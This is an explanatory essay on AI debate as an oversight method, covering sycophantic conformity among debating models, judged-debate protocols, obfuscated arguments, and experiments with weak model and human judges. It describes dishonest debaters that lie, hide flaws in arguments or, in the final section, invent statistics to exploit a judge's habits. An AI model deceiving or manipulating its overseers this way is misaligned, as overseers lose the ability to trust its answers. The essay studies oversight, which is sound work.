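Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, define sycophancy between models as agreeing with another model so much that harmony takes priority over the task. A debater's task is to keep an accurate answer when others disagree. A judge's task is to assess the arguments independently, so a judge is sycophantic if it echoes a polished or confident answer without checking it. By this definition, a model can change its answer without being sycophantic if it has a reason.

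Each debate ran for five rounds between two or three models, using Qwen3-32B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The tests were MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and a set of common-sense questions. The table compares consensus debate with a single answer from the best model in each group.

| Group | MMLU-Pro, alone | MMLU-Pro, debate | Common sense, alone | Common sense, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
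| Two Qwen | 66.5 | 66.6 | 85.5 | 83.6 |
| Two Llama | 62.9 | 62.0 | 85.0 | 83.7 |
| One of each | 66.5 | 65.8 | 85.5 | 81.0 |
| Three Qwen | 66.5 | 72.1 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Three Llama | 62.9 | 65.2 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | 66.5 | 73.0 | 85.5 | 85.9 |
| One Qwen, two Llama | 66.5 | 70.4 | 85.5 | 84.9 |

According to the paper's abstract, sycophancy makes debate less accurate than a single model. The results for pairs fit that claim, since they did worse than a single model in five of six comparisons. But groups of three did better than a single model in six of eight, with gains of 2 to 7 points on MMLU-Pro. Three models can outvote a mistake and two cannot, so the gains may come from voting instead of discussion.

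Yao and colleagues also looked at questions on which the models disagreed at first and at least one was right, and measured how often the debate failed to end with every model giving the right answer. For two Llama models on common-sense questions, this happened 86 percent of the time. The researchers call this "disagreement collapse", which suggests that the models gave in, but the figure also includes debates that ended with the models still disagreeing.

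Too much deference can even prolong a disagreement. If two models disagree and each independently adopts the other's answer 80 percent of the time, both switch in 64 percent of cases, which only swaps their answers, and neither switches in another 4 percent. They therefore still disagree 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if each switched half the time. This may partly explain why *CONSENSAGENT*, by Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang, found that models that reinforce one another's answers need extra rounds to reach a consensus, which makes the debate more expensive.

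To test whether sycophancy caused the wasted disagreements, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate how far each debater echoed the others. On the common-sense questions, models with higher ratings abandoned right answers much more often (a correlation of 0.90). But they had told GPT-5-mini to look for answers that changed to match other models' answers. A model that often abandons right answers for another model's wrong ones would score high on both measures almost by definition, which makes the correlation weaker evidence that sycophancy was the cause.

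### What reduces conformity, and at what cost

Making models more stubborn isn't enough to make a harmful discussion useful. If a group starts at 85 percent accuracy, and discussion corrects 30 percent of wrong answers and overturns 10 percent of right ones, it gains 4.5 points and loses 8.5. Halving both rates cuts the net loss from 4 points to 2, but skipping the discussion would avoid the loss entirely. A remedy can make the discussion useful only if it reduces the overturn rate by a larger proportion than the correction rate.

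Few remedies seem to help models resist wrong answers from a group while still accepting right ones. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* tested models against groups that were unanimously right and groups that were unanimously wrong. Six methods for reducing conformity shared a trade-off, in which models that resisted wrong answers more were less willing to accept right ones. One method did better than the trade-off predicted, but only under a particular condition.

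#### Hide who said what

In a standard debate prompt, a model sees its own last answer under a heading such as "your most recent opinion" and the rest under "other agents' opinions". In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) removed those headings and showed the answers in random order. They also extended the urn model of debate, which they had proposed earlier, to explain why the headings matter.

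In the earlier version, a model adds a ball to its urn for each answer it reads. In the new version, it can add more balls for another model's answer than for its own. For example, an urn might start with six balls for the model's own answer and four for the other model's. If the model adds one ball for its own answer and five for the other, the totals are seven and nine, so it leans towards the other model's answer. If it adds three for each, the totals are nine and seven, and it still leans towards its own. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the different result comes only from the labels.

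To measure this in real models, Choi and colleagues had five copies of a model answer a question and showed each copy one other copy's answer. When the two answers differed, the researchers recorded how often the copy adopted the other answer and how often it kept its own. Copies of the same model are equally good on average, so neither answer deserves more weight because of which copy gave it.

On medical questions, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 adopted the other copy's answer in 80 percent of disagreements and kept its own in 19 percent. Without the labels, those figures were 51 and 49 percent. Labels pushed the model towards the other copy's answer in 18 of the 20 combinations of five models and four tests. One of the two exceptions was Mistral on school maths, which kept its own answer more than twice as often as it adopted the other copy's.

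This seems to conflict with Chae and colleagues' finding that all ten judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own. But a judge gives a score, while a debater is told to consider the other agents' opinions and write an updated response. Some models may take that instruction as a request to change their answer.

Hiding the labels also improved the balance between useful and harmful changes. When the same Qwen model answered the medical questions, wrong peers overturned right answers 64.3 percent less often, while right peers corrected wrong answers only 14.9 percent less often. This is the kind of change the inequality requires. Yet the final vote's accuracy was largely unchanged across the models and tests that Choi and colleagues checked. Hiding the labels helps only when models disagree, and a vote among five copies already reduces the harm from a single bad switch.

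Their theory doesn't predict higher accuracy either, because hiding names gives the models no new information. Hiding names could even remove useful information if one debater is a real expert. Choi and colleagues tested for this by telling one copy that it was a doctor, but the others deferred to the "doctor" less often than to a general assistant, even when they could see the labels. Since the "doctor" and the assistant had similar accuracy, that test couldn't show what would happen with a real expert.

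#### Mix agreeable and stubborn debaters

Yao and colleagues wrote eight prompts that ranged from a "troublemaker", who reasons independently and is willing to disagree, to a "peacemaker", who seeks agreement even if that makes its answers less accurate. They then tested pairs of debaters with every combination of these prompts, including the option of no special role.

They recommend mixing the two kinds, but the gains from roles were tiny. On the common-sense questions, two Qwen models scored 83.6 percent without roles and 83.9 with the best of 45 combinations. A Qwen and a Llama scored 81.0 without roles and 82.1 with the best of 81 combinations. With so many combinations, some will score higher by chance, so the best result makes roles look more useful than they are. The Qwen and Llama pair also did best with two troublemakers, not a mixture. One Qwen answering alone scored higher still,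 at 85.5 percent.

The worst combinations of personalities usually had very agreeable debaters. For the Qwen and Llama pair on MMLU-Pro, the best and worst combinations were 5.9 points apart. So it makes sense to avoid telling debaters to be agreeable, but there is little reason to search for the ideal combination. Giving a judge the same range of personalities barely affected the results.

#### Assign an opponent

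A troublemaker can still agree with the other models, so a stricter remedy is to tell one model to play devil's advocate and attack whatever answer the others prefer.

Research on people suggests that a sincere dissenter is more useful than an assigned one. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001) that groups came up with more and better solutions when one member really disagreed than when a member played devil's advocate. This may not carry over to language models, which can't tell whether another debater's objection is sincere unless the prompt includes that information. But a model that reached a different answer on its own at least had some reason for it, and didn't have to invent one as a model assigned to object would.

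The value of an assigned opponent also depends on how accurate the first answers are. If the group's preferred answer is right 85 percent of the time, the opponent will attack a right answer in 85 of 100 debates. Its objections would have to change wrong answers at more than 5.7 times the rate they change right ones to do more good than harm. The founder has a better option because her third model already disagrees with the other two. She can ask it to defend nine months and explain what the others left out.

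#### Record private answers first

Having each model answer before it sees the others' answers is good practice, but it doesn't prevent conformity. Wynn and colleagues, Yao and colleagues, and Choi and colleagues all did this, and their models still gave way to one another.

Showing a model its own first answer doesn't stop it from giving way either. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), the model answers alone, rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and then reads answers from six simulated peers. Its first answer stays in the chat while it reconsiders. The main result is that wrong peers mislead models more easily than right peers correct them.

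Private answers are useful mainly to the person running the debate. Without them, she can't calculate the correction and overturn rates or go back to a vote on the first answers if the discussion goes badly.

### Try a wrong answer on purpose

The founder can check how easily her third model gives way before she trusts its agreement. She starts several new chats, each containing the model's estimate of nine months and its reasoning. In one, she only asks it to reconsider. In another, she adds that a second model answered six months, and in a third, that a second model answered fifteen. She gives no reasons for either number and repeats each version three or four times.

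If the estimate changes when she only asks the model to reconsider, it was never very firm. If it stays at nine until the model sees another number, the model is responding to that number. A small adjustment could be sensible, since another model's estimate is some evidence even without reasons. But if the model moves to fifteen as readily as to six, its agreement with the other two is almost no evidence of how long large companies take to sign.

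## Set two models against each other before a judge

When the founder let her three models revise their estimates, they could end their disagreement just by giving way. In a judged debate, one model defends six months, another defends nine, and a judge decides. Neither model may concede, so conformity between them can't spoil the verdict, but a skilful case for the wrong figure can still persuade the judge.

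### Run the debate

1. The founder writes down the question and the two answers. The judge gives its own answer before it reads any arguments.
2. She assigns one answer to each debater, in separate chats.
3. Each debater writes an opening speech without seeing the other's.
4. Each debater reads both openings and writes a reply, again without seeing the other's reply. They repeat this for a number of rounds that she fixed in advance.
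5. The judge reads all the speeches and states how likely each answer is to be right.
6. She gives the same speeches to a fresh copy of the judge in the opposite order and averages the two verdicts.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* takes account of the judge's first answer because it shows whether the debate changed anything. Irving and colleagues suggested simultaneous speeches as one remedy in case taking turns favours whoever speaks first or last.

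The last step is the order check she can also run on a single chatbot. If the judge gives nine months an 80 percent chance when that case comes first and 50 percent when it comes second, the average is 65. If the figures are 80 and 20, the average is 50, and the order of the speeches accounts for the judge's entire preference. When the debaters are two different models, she should also run the debate with the sides exchanged. Otherwise, a win for nine months may only mean that the model arguing for it writes better.

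The debaters also need rules about evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), two models accuse different suspects in a detective story. Over six turns they reconstruct the scene, argue and rebut. They may interpret the evidence differently but not invent any, so a judge with the story at hand can check every factual claim. The founder's debaters have no text like this unless she supplies one. She could give both the same records of past sales and tell them to quote from those records.

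### Compare it with one advocate, and with none

Researchers test whether the opponent adds anything by running the same judge in two simpler conditions. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer and the judge decides whether to accept that answer. In direct answering, the judge answers the question without any arguments.

According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), experiments with human and model judges have found consultancy less accurate than debate when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. How the consultant's side is chosen matters a great deal. Suppose a judge accepts the consultant's answer 90 percent of the time, whether or not it is right. If a coin toss picks the consultant's side, the judge is right 50 percent of the time. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it believes. If that belief is right 80 percent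 of the time, the same judge is right 74 percent of the time. A debate that scored 70 percent would beat consultancy with a coin toss but lose to open consultancy.

Open consultancy is the fairer comparison for the founder, since nobody assigns her chatbot a false answer to defend when she asks it an ordinary question. Direct answering is also a useful comparison, because if the judge does better without hearing any arguments, the debate has only exposed it to persuasion.

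### Why two copies of one model might be enough

Irving and colleagues proposed self-play, in which two copies of one model debate each other. This keeps the debaters about equally strong, which matters because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent couldn't refute. The copies would likely share blind spots, so the hope of offsetting bias depends on their opposite rewards.

In an example from the FAR.AI talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the judge is 75 percent confident in debater A's answer, so A gets a small positive reward and B a small negative one. The copy defending nine months therefore gains by pointing out a flaw in the argument for six, which the other copy has no reason to mention.

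Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but saw that nobody has a definition of honesty to base the reward on. The debaters could collect it by telling the same consistent lie. In the paper's proposal, debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Experimenters usually assign the sides anyway, because they want to know whether a debater defending the truth wins against a determined opponent.

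We can put the central premise, that refuting a lie is easier than sustaining one, as an inequality. Suppose one model defends an answer that is right half the time. Its case persuades the judge to accept a share *h* of the right answers and a share *d* of the wrong ones. The judge's accuracy is then

½ + (*h* − *d*)/2.

Now a critic replies. It talks the judge out of a share *r* of the wrong answers that the judge would have accepted, and out of a share *s* of the right ones. Accuracy becomes

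½ + [*h*(1 − *s*) − *d*(1 − *r*)]/2,

which is an improvement only if *d*·*r* is greater than *h*·*s*.

If a judge sees equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and accepts 80 percent of the right ones and 60 percent of the wrong ones, its accuracy is 60 percent. A critic that persuades the judge to reject half of the wrong answers it would have accepted, and a tenth of the right ones, raises accuracy to 71 percent. A critic that is merely eloquent, and persuades the judge to reject half of each, lowers accuracy to 55 percent.

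Opposite rewards can raise *r* only for errors that the critic can recognise. If both copies estimate that large companies sign within six months, the copy defending nine months will miss the fact that would win the debate, however hard it argues.

### What a limited judge could settle

Irving and colleagues also asked how hard a question could be and still be settled by a debate in which both sides played perfectly. They replaced the human judge with a program that must finish in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square. Without the debaters, this judge can settle only questions that can be solved in polynomial time.

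If a model gives the judge a proposed solution, the judge can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as a very large sudoku. Computer scientists call this class NP. With a debate of polynomial length, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes working out who wins a board game of limited length from a given position. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

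The extra power comes from making the debaters narrow their dispute until the judge can check what is left. One of the paper's examples is counting the prime numbers up to a million. There are 78,498, too many for the judge to find one by one. Suppose Alice claims 78,500. She must state how many are in each half of the range, and the judge checks that her two figures add up to 78,500. Because the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, and Alice splits it in the same way. After 20 rounds, one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. If Alice had given the correct count at the start, Bob would have had no false half to pick.

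The judge in this example settles a question about a million numbers with some additions and one test. But Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies. The proof requires debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge that never makes a mistake, which is very different from a person reading arguments about enterprise sales.

"AI safety via debate" tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. The debaters were search programs that could see the picture, and the judge was a small neural network that couldn't. One debater named the true digit and the other a false one. They then took turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge had seen six. The judge identified 59.4 percent of the digits from six random pixels, but after a debate it sided with the honest debater 88.9 percent of the time.

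When the liar didn't have to name its digit in advance, the honest side won only 74.4 percent of the time, because the liar could change its story as the pixels appeared. This is a good reason to make debaters state their answers before they argue. The honest side also won more often when it moved second (90.4 percent) than when it moved first (87.4 percent).

The digit experiment favored debate in two ways that won't usually apply. Neither side could lie about a pixel, whereas a language model can misquote a document or make one up. And part of the improvement may come from the judge seeing chosen pixels instead of random ones, which has little to do with the debaters opposing each other.

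### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Bob won the argument about primes because he always knew which half was wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on trials with human debaters and judges, and found that honest debaters often can't identify the wrong part, because a dishonest debater can often construct an argument whose fatal error is very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no fix for it.

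*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses code review to show how a debate should work. Alice submits a large change to a program, and Bob claims that one function returns a wrong value. Alice traces the function step by step. Bob disputes a single step, which uses a library of existing code, and Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the documentation is for a different version. The judge now only has to check which version is installed, without understanding the rest of the program.

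Suppose instead that the program has 200 functions and works only if they all do. One of them has a bug, and neither Alice nor Bob can find it. Bob may be sure the program fails, but if he has to challenge one function, he has a 1 in 200 chance of choosing the one with the bug. The judge can't take his word that there is a bug somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a program that works.

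Using a different model as Bob might help if it could find the bug, but increasing Bob's reward wouldn't, since Bob already has an incentive to find it.

#### Ask for probabilities instead

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol that gives the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. Bob wins if Alice can't find an estimate that is clearly wrong.

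In the example, Bob can give every function a 99.5 percent chance of being correct, which is accurate for someone who knows that one of the 200 is faulty but not which one. Alice doesn't know which one either, so she can't reliably show that any of his estimates is wrong, and she gains nothing by having hidden the bug from both of them.

But Bob could give the same estimates for a program with no bugs. Each estimate of 99.5 percent would then be only half a percentage point too low, so Alice would gain almost nothing by correcting one. Yet 200 such estimates are also compatible with a program that never works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need to assume stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't have a large effect on the probability of the main one.

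An argument that needs every one of its 200 steps fails this condition. Suppose Alice instead offers 200 tests, and her conclusion holds if more than half are sound. If each has a 0.5 percent chance of being unsound, one is unsound on average, and the chance that at least 100 are unsound is at most 1 percent, so Bob's small reductions no longer matter.

Under their assumptions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument, made up of claims it can settle, wins against any estimator. They also prove that an honest estimator using a comparable amount of computation wins on average against a dishonest prover, even if the argument is unstable. The protocol therefore rejects unstable arguments whether or not they are correct. This is sensible when accepting a false claim would be dangerous, but it may rule out many correct proofs and plans.

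The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly. The theorem is about debaters that have learned to play the game nearly as well as possible, and prompting two chatbots to act as prover and estimator doesn't make them that skilled.

### Experiments in which the debaters knew more

The first experiments with written arguments shaped how researchers test debate, though they date from a time when language models were far weaker than today's. In 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues published two papers whose titles state their results, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* and *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Both used questions from QuALITY, a test about long passages. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) concludes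 more narrowly from these results that short debates may not be enough to help a judge who lacks full access to the information.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), with debaters from New York University who could read a passage that the judges could not. Debate beat consultancy, and in the 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said that it also left judges better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to how often they were right. Many of the errors in consultancy occurred because consultants withheld the relevant part of the passage, which an opponent in a debate can quote.

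Unlike the judges in that experiment, the founder starts with a strong opinion, so her verdict on a debate could be less reliable than theirs.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models with access to a passage defended different answers to a question about it, and a judge without access chose between them. Model judges were right 76 percent of the time, up from 48 percent without the debate, and human judges were right 88 percent of the time, up from 60 percent. Since there were only two answers, the model judges did about as well without the debate as they would have by guessing.

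Khan and colleagues also selected debaters that were better at persuading the judge, without telling them which answers were true. Judges became more accurate. Persuasive skill helped the side with the truth more than the side without it, presumably because a skilled debater can make better use of a passage that supports its case.

### When the judge can see everything

When the judge can't read the passage being debated, it is hard to tell how much the debate helps. The judge also receives quotations from the passage, which could be useful on their own. Giving the judge the same quotations without the speeches would show how much the arguing adds.

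*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debate also helps on tasks without a hidden passage. It added mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images, where the debaters were more capable than the judge but had no extra information. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. Compared with having the judge answer directly, debate helped mainly when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Results on the other tasks were mixed.

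Khan and colleagues had also run a few tests without hidden information. As Kenton and colleagues point out, debate did no better there than ordinary question answering. But the judge was the same model as the debaters, so it had no stronger model to learn from.

With the hidden passage, debate became more accurate as debaters improved, but *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found no such pattern on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Debaters' success stayed flat as they became more capable, while the judge's success rose with its own general ability. The inequality predicts this result if better debaters are better at both lying and refuting. Skill may have helped both sides equally because there was no passage to quote.

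The debaters mostly gave speeches, and none of these debates forced them to narrow their dispute the way Alice and Bob did with the primes. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues examine that format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (2026).

### A critic that may agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, is the most useful recent experiment for someone choosing between debate and a simpler check. The same model served as proposer and critic, and a weaker model from the same developer was the judge. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution, so the critic had no hidden text to quote. The critic decided whether to agree or disagree with the solution and explained why.

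They scored the judges by macro-F1. The F1 score for "correct" verdicts combines the share of those verdicts that were right with the share of correct solutions the judge recognised. Macro-F1 averages this with the F1 score for "incorrect" verdicts. A judge that approves everything scores low on this measure. If 60 of 100 solutions are right, its accuracy is 60 percent but its macro-F1 is 37.5.

The table gives macro-F1 scores out of 100 and includes maths problems that Elasky and colleagues added later. In the first column of scores, the judge sees only the proposer's solution. In the second, the proposer also defends it, a setup called open consultancy. In the third, the judge sees the solution and the critic's opening message, and in the fourth, the full debate with rebuttals.

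| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Defended | First critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Programming | gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
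| Maths | Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Maths | gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

On the puzzles, and on programming with the larger Qwen debater, the judge scored 14 to 19 points higher with the critic than when it saw only the solution. Almost all of that gain came from the critic's first message. With these pairs, the judge gave the same verdict after the opening as after the full debate in 94 to 99 percent of cases.

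The maths results show how comparing debate with consultancy can make debate look better than it is. In all three pairings, hearing the proposer defend its solution made the judge worse, by 7 to 11 points. With gpt-oss, full debate beat consultancy by 6 points, but the opponent only undid the proposer's persuasion, leaving the judge where it had been before anyone argued.

#### What separated the successes from the failures

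In the five original pairings, on puzzles and programming, debate helped only where the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could. Elasky and colleagues also reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had done its own checking. In the pairings where debate helped, the judge had done so in at least 91 percent of the full debates. The smaller gpt-oss, as judge, checked 82 percent of the time when it heard only the proposer, but 31 percent of the time in a debate, where it mostly summarised what the critic had said.

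When debate worked, it mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points. They rejected right solutions about as often as before. Accepting a wrong solution is the more harmful mistake if developers use the verdicts as training rewards, as in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), because the model learns to repeat the error.

Five pairings are too few to establish the rule about critics and judges, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Debate's gain over consultancy also depends on the prompt's wording. With a simpler prompt, the consultancy judge improved, and the gain for the larger Qwen pairing on programming fell from 14 points to 7. Debate also beat consultancy on plain accuracy, by about 11 points on both sets of puzzles and 8 on programming with the larger Qwen models. This check matters because macro-F1 might have favoured debate,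 since consultancy judges tend to approve too much.

#### A second opinion more than a contest

In the successful pairings, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's own, so the judge had in effect adopted the critic's opinion. Elasky and colleagues later found that on the programming problems, the recall of the larger pairing's judge (the share of cases it identified correctly) dropped from 88 percent to 47 percent when the critic was wrong. The critic probably made its mistakes on harder problems, which would explain some of the drop. Elasky's team still suspected that the judge was often simply accepting the critic's opinion, despite all the checking in its transcripts.

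If the judge just follows a stronger critic, the founder could skip the judge and ask the critic. A separate judge is worth having when the founder can't trust the stronger model, but the critic in this experiment had no reason to deceive anyone. The gain came from having a capable model examine a finished answer and a judge use what it found. Opposite rewards can't explain the gain, since the critic was free to agree and had no stake in winning, and neither can different training, since the critic was a copy of the proposer.

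### What the founder should ask for

Before arranging a full debate, the founder can try a simpler version. She asks one model for an answer with reasons, then gives it to a strong model in a new chat and asks whether it agrees and what the most serious error is, if there is one. She then checks that error herself. Telling the second model to find fault no matter what would push it to attack right answers too, which is the *s* in the inequality.

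A debate with assigned sides makes more sense when two answers are plausible and the debaters have read more than the judge. Suppose she has 300 pages of emails from past sales to large companies and no time to read them. She gives the emails to both debaters and requires exact quotations with dates. The debater arguing that a sale takes six months may cite only the quickest one, but its opponent can cite the four that took longer. She can look up each quotation in seconds, and a debater that invents one should lose.

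Without the emails, both debaters would argue from general knowledge, and she would have little to check except how well they wrote. Irving and colleagues suggest recording the judge's opinion after each speech, which would help her notice this. If the judge moves from six months to nine, back to six, and then to nine again after the last speech, the debate hasn't settled the question, and another round would probably move the judge back to six.

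## Choose the judge: a person, a model or a panel

Better debaters won't help if the judge changes its mind after every speech. Debaters can be entirely one-sided because each has an opponent to challenge it, but nobody challenges the judge. The judge's existing beliefs about the question can decide the verdict, as can habits such as trusting the first speaker or the longer speech.

The founder could judge the debate herself, give it to a model, or collect several verdicts and count them.

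### People and models judge the same debates

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of opposing statements, ten for each of ten topics such as quantum computers, black-hole images and supersonic aircraft. One pair was about American policy in the 1970s. In the true statement, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. In the false one, it funded exploratory research and then decided the idea wasn't viable. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, giving each side three speeches of up to 100 words. Judges chose a statement, read the debate and chose again. The study analysed 507 judgments by people and more than 75,000 by models.

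Among the 92 people who only read a debate and then answered again about the same statements, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Nineteen corrected a wrong answer and four abandoned a right one. Another 80 people questioned a single consultant, which argued for one of the two statements. Their accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, as 16 corrected a wrong answer and 18 abandoned a right one. But their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, more than it did after a debate (58 to 68).

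The 16-point gain probably overstates what debate does. The researchers made sure that about half of the people in each condition began with the right general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft exist. They didn't balance people's initial answers to the specific question, and the debate group happened to start well below 50 percent, which left it more room to improve. The group's final score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the data from these 92 people alone can't rule out guessing.

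Two other groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it with others. Including them brings the total to 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48 to 59 percent after they read the debate and before any discussion. They corrected 35 percent of their wrong answers and abandoned 16 percent of their right ones. A gain of about ten points is therefore a better estimate, and still a clear improvement.

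The results for models were mixed. The table shows the percentage of right answers from judges that had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4 | 62.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |
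| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2 | 58.6 |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's loss fell just short.

All three small models did worse after the debate, largely because of the order of the speeches. Llama was right 83.3 percent of the time when the true side spoke first and 42.4 percent when it spoke second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7 and 27.3 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear preference for the first or second speaker.

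Every model was right more often before the debate than people were after it. For facts like these, the founder would do better to ask a model directly than to read a debate and decide for herself. But these facts were probably in the models' training data. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks, which would explain why people gained more than the models did. The founder's own sales records are not in any model's training data, so a model judging a debate about them could be in the same position as those people.

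The study has other limits. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts in each field check them. The questions needed specialist knowledge but no long chain of reasoning, so the results may not apply to a complicated plan or proof. Claude Opus 4.5 was also not far ahead of the stronger model judges, and debate might help more when the judge knows much less than the debaters.

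### What the judge already believes

Reading the debates helped people who began with the wrong general belief most, raising their accuracy from 20 to 44 percent, but they were still wrong more often than right. Accuracy among those who began with the right belief rose from 62 to 70 percent, so the gap between the groups narrowed from 42 points to 26.

The researchers gave each judge model a belief by writing it into the judge's instructions. Debate mostly strengthened that belief in Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91 to 93 percent when the belief was correct and fell from 13 to 8 percent when it was false. GPT-5.2's accuracy changed more, rising from 86 to 99 percent with a correct belief and falling from 17 to 6 percent with a false one. Debate weakened the false belief in Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy rose from 4 to 20 percent.

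These judges may have been following instructions rather than weighing evidence. Their prompt told them to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and a model could prioritize either instruction. A founder who tells a judge she expects contracts to take six months creates a milder version of the same problem.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested judges who already held beliefs about the topic. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who assessed factual claims from a set of 121. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o argued from scientific sources, either as two opposing debaters or as one consultant with an assigned side, and the judges could ask questions. The table shows the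 percentage of correct answers before and after these discussions.

| Judges | Debate | One consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |

Debate made both mainstream judges and sceptics about seven points more accurate. The paper's summary reports a larger improvement for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7) because it compares debate with consultancy, and the consultant made mainstream judges less accurate. When the consultant argued against a right answer, only 40 percent of mainstream judges kept that answer, compared with 61 percent of sceptics.

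The paper's breakdown of the consultancy sessions also allows a comparison between debate and open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its own side. Judges accepted the consultant's answer 84 percent of the time when it was right and 63 percent when it was wrong. If they responded the same way to a consultant that chose its own side, they would be right more often than after a debate as long as the consultant was right more than about 70 percent of the time. So the experiment is good evidence that two assigned advocates are better than one, but the founder can't tell from it whether a debate is better than an ordinary answer from a good chatbot.

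Debate did give people a better sense of how sure to be. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. People scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing one consultant, which is worse than if they had said 50 percent every time.

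GPT-4o also judged the debates while playing each participant, based on their age, politics and views on COVID-19. It was right 78.5 percent of the time when the debaters also had the profile, compared with 69.8 percent without a role. Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, became less accurate with a planted false belief. Carro and colleagues suggest that the two methods may differ in how strongly the assigned beliefs override the model's existing knowledge. It isn't obvious why playing a particular person should make GPT-4o more accurate, so it would be premature to rely on this method.

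### Debaters can exploit a judge's habits

Average accuracy doesn't show how easily a dishonest debater can exploit a judge. Suppose two judges are each right on 80 percent of test questions. The first makes its mistakes at random, so the debater can't predict them. The second believes any claim that comes with a precise statistic, and it fails on the fifth of test questions that include a false one. The debater can invent a statistic in every debate before the second judge and win far more than a fifth of them.

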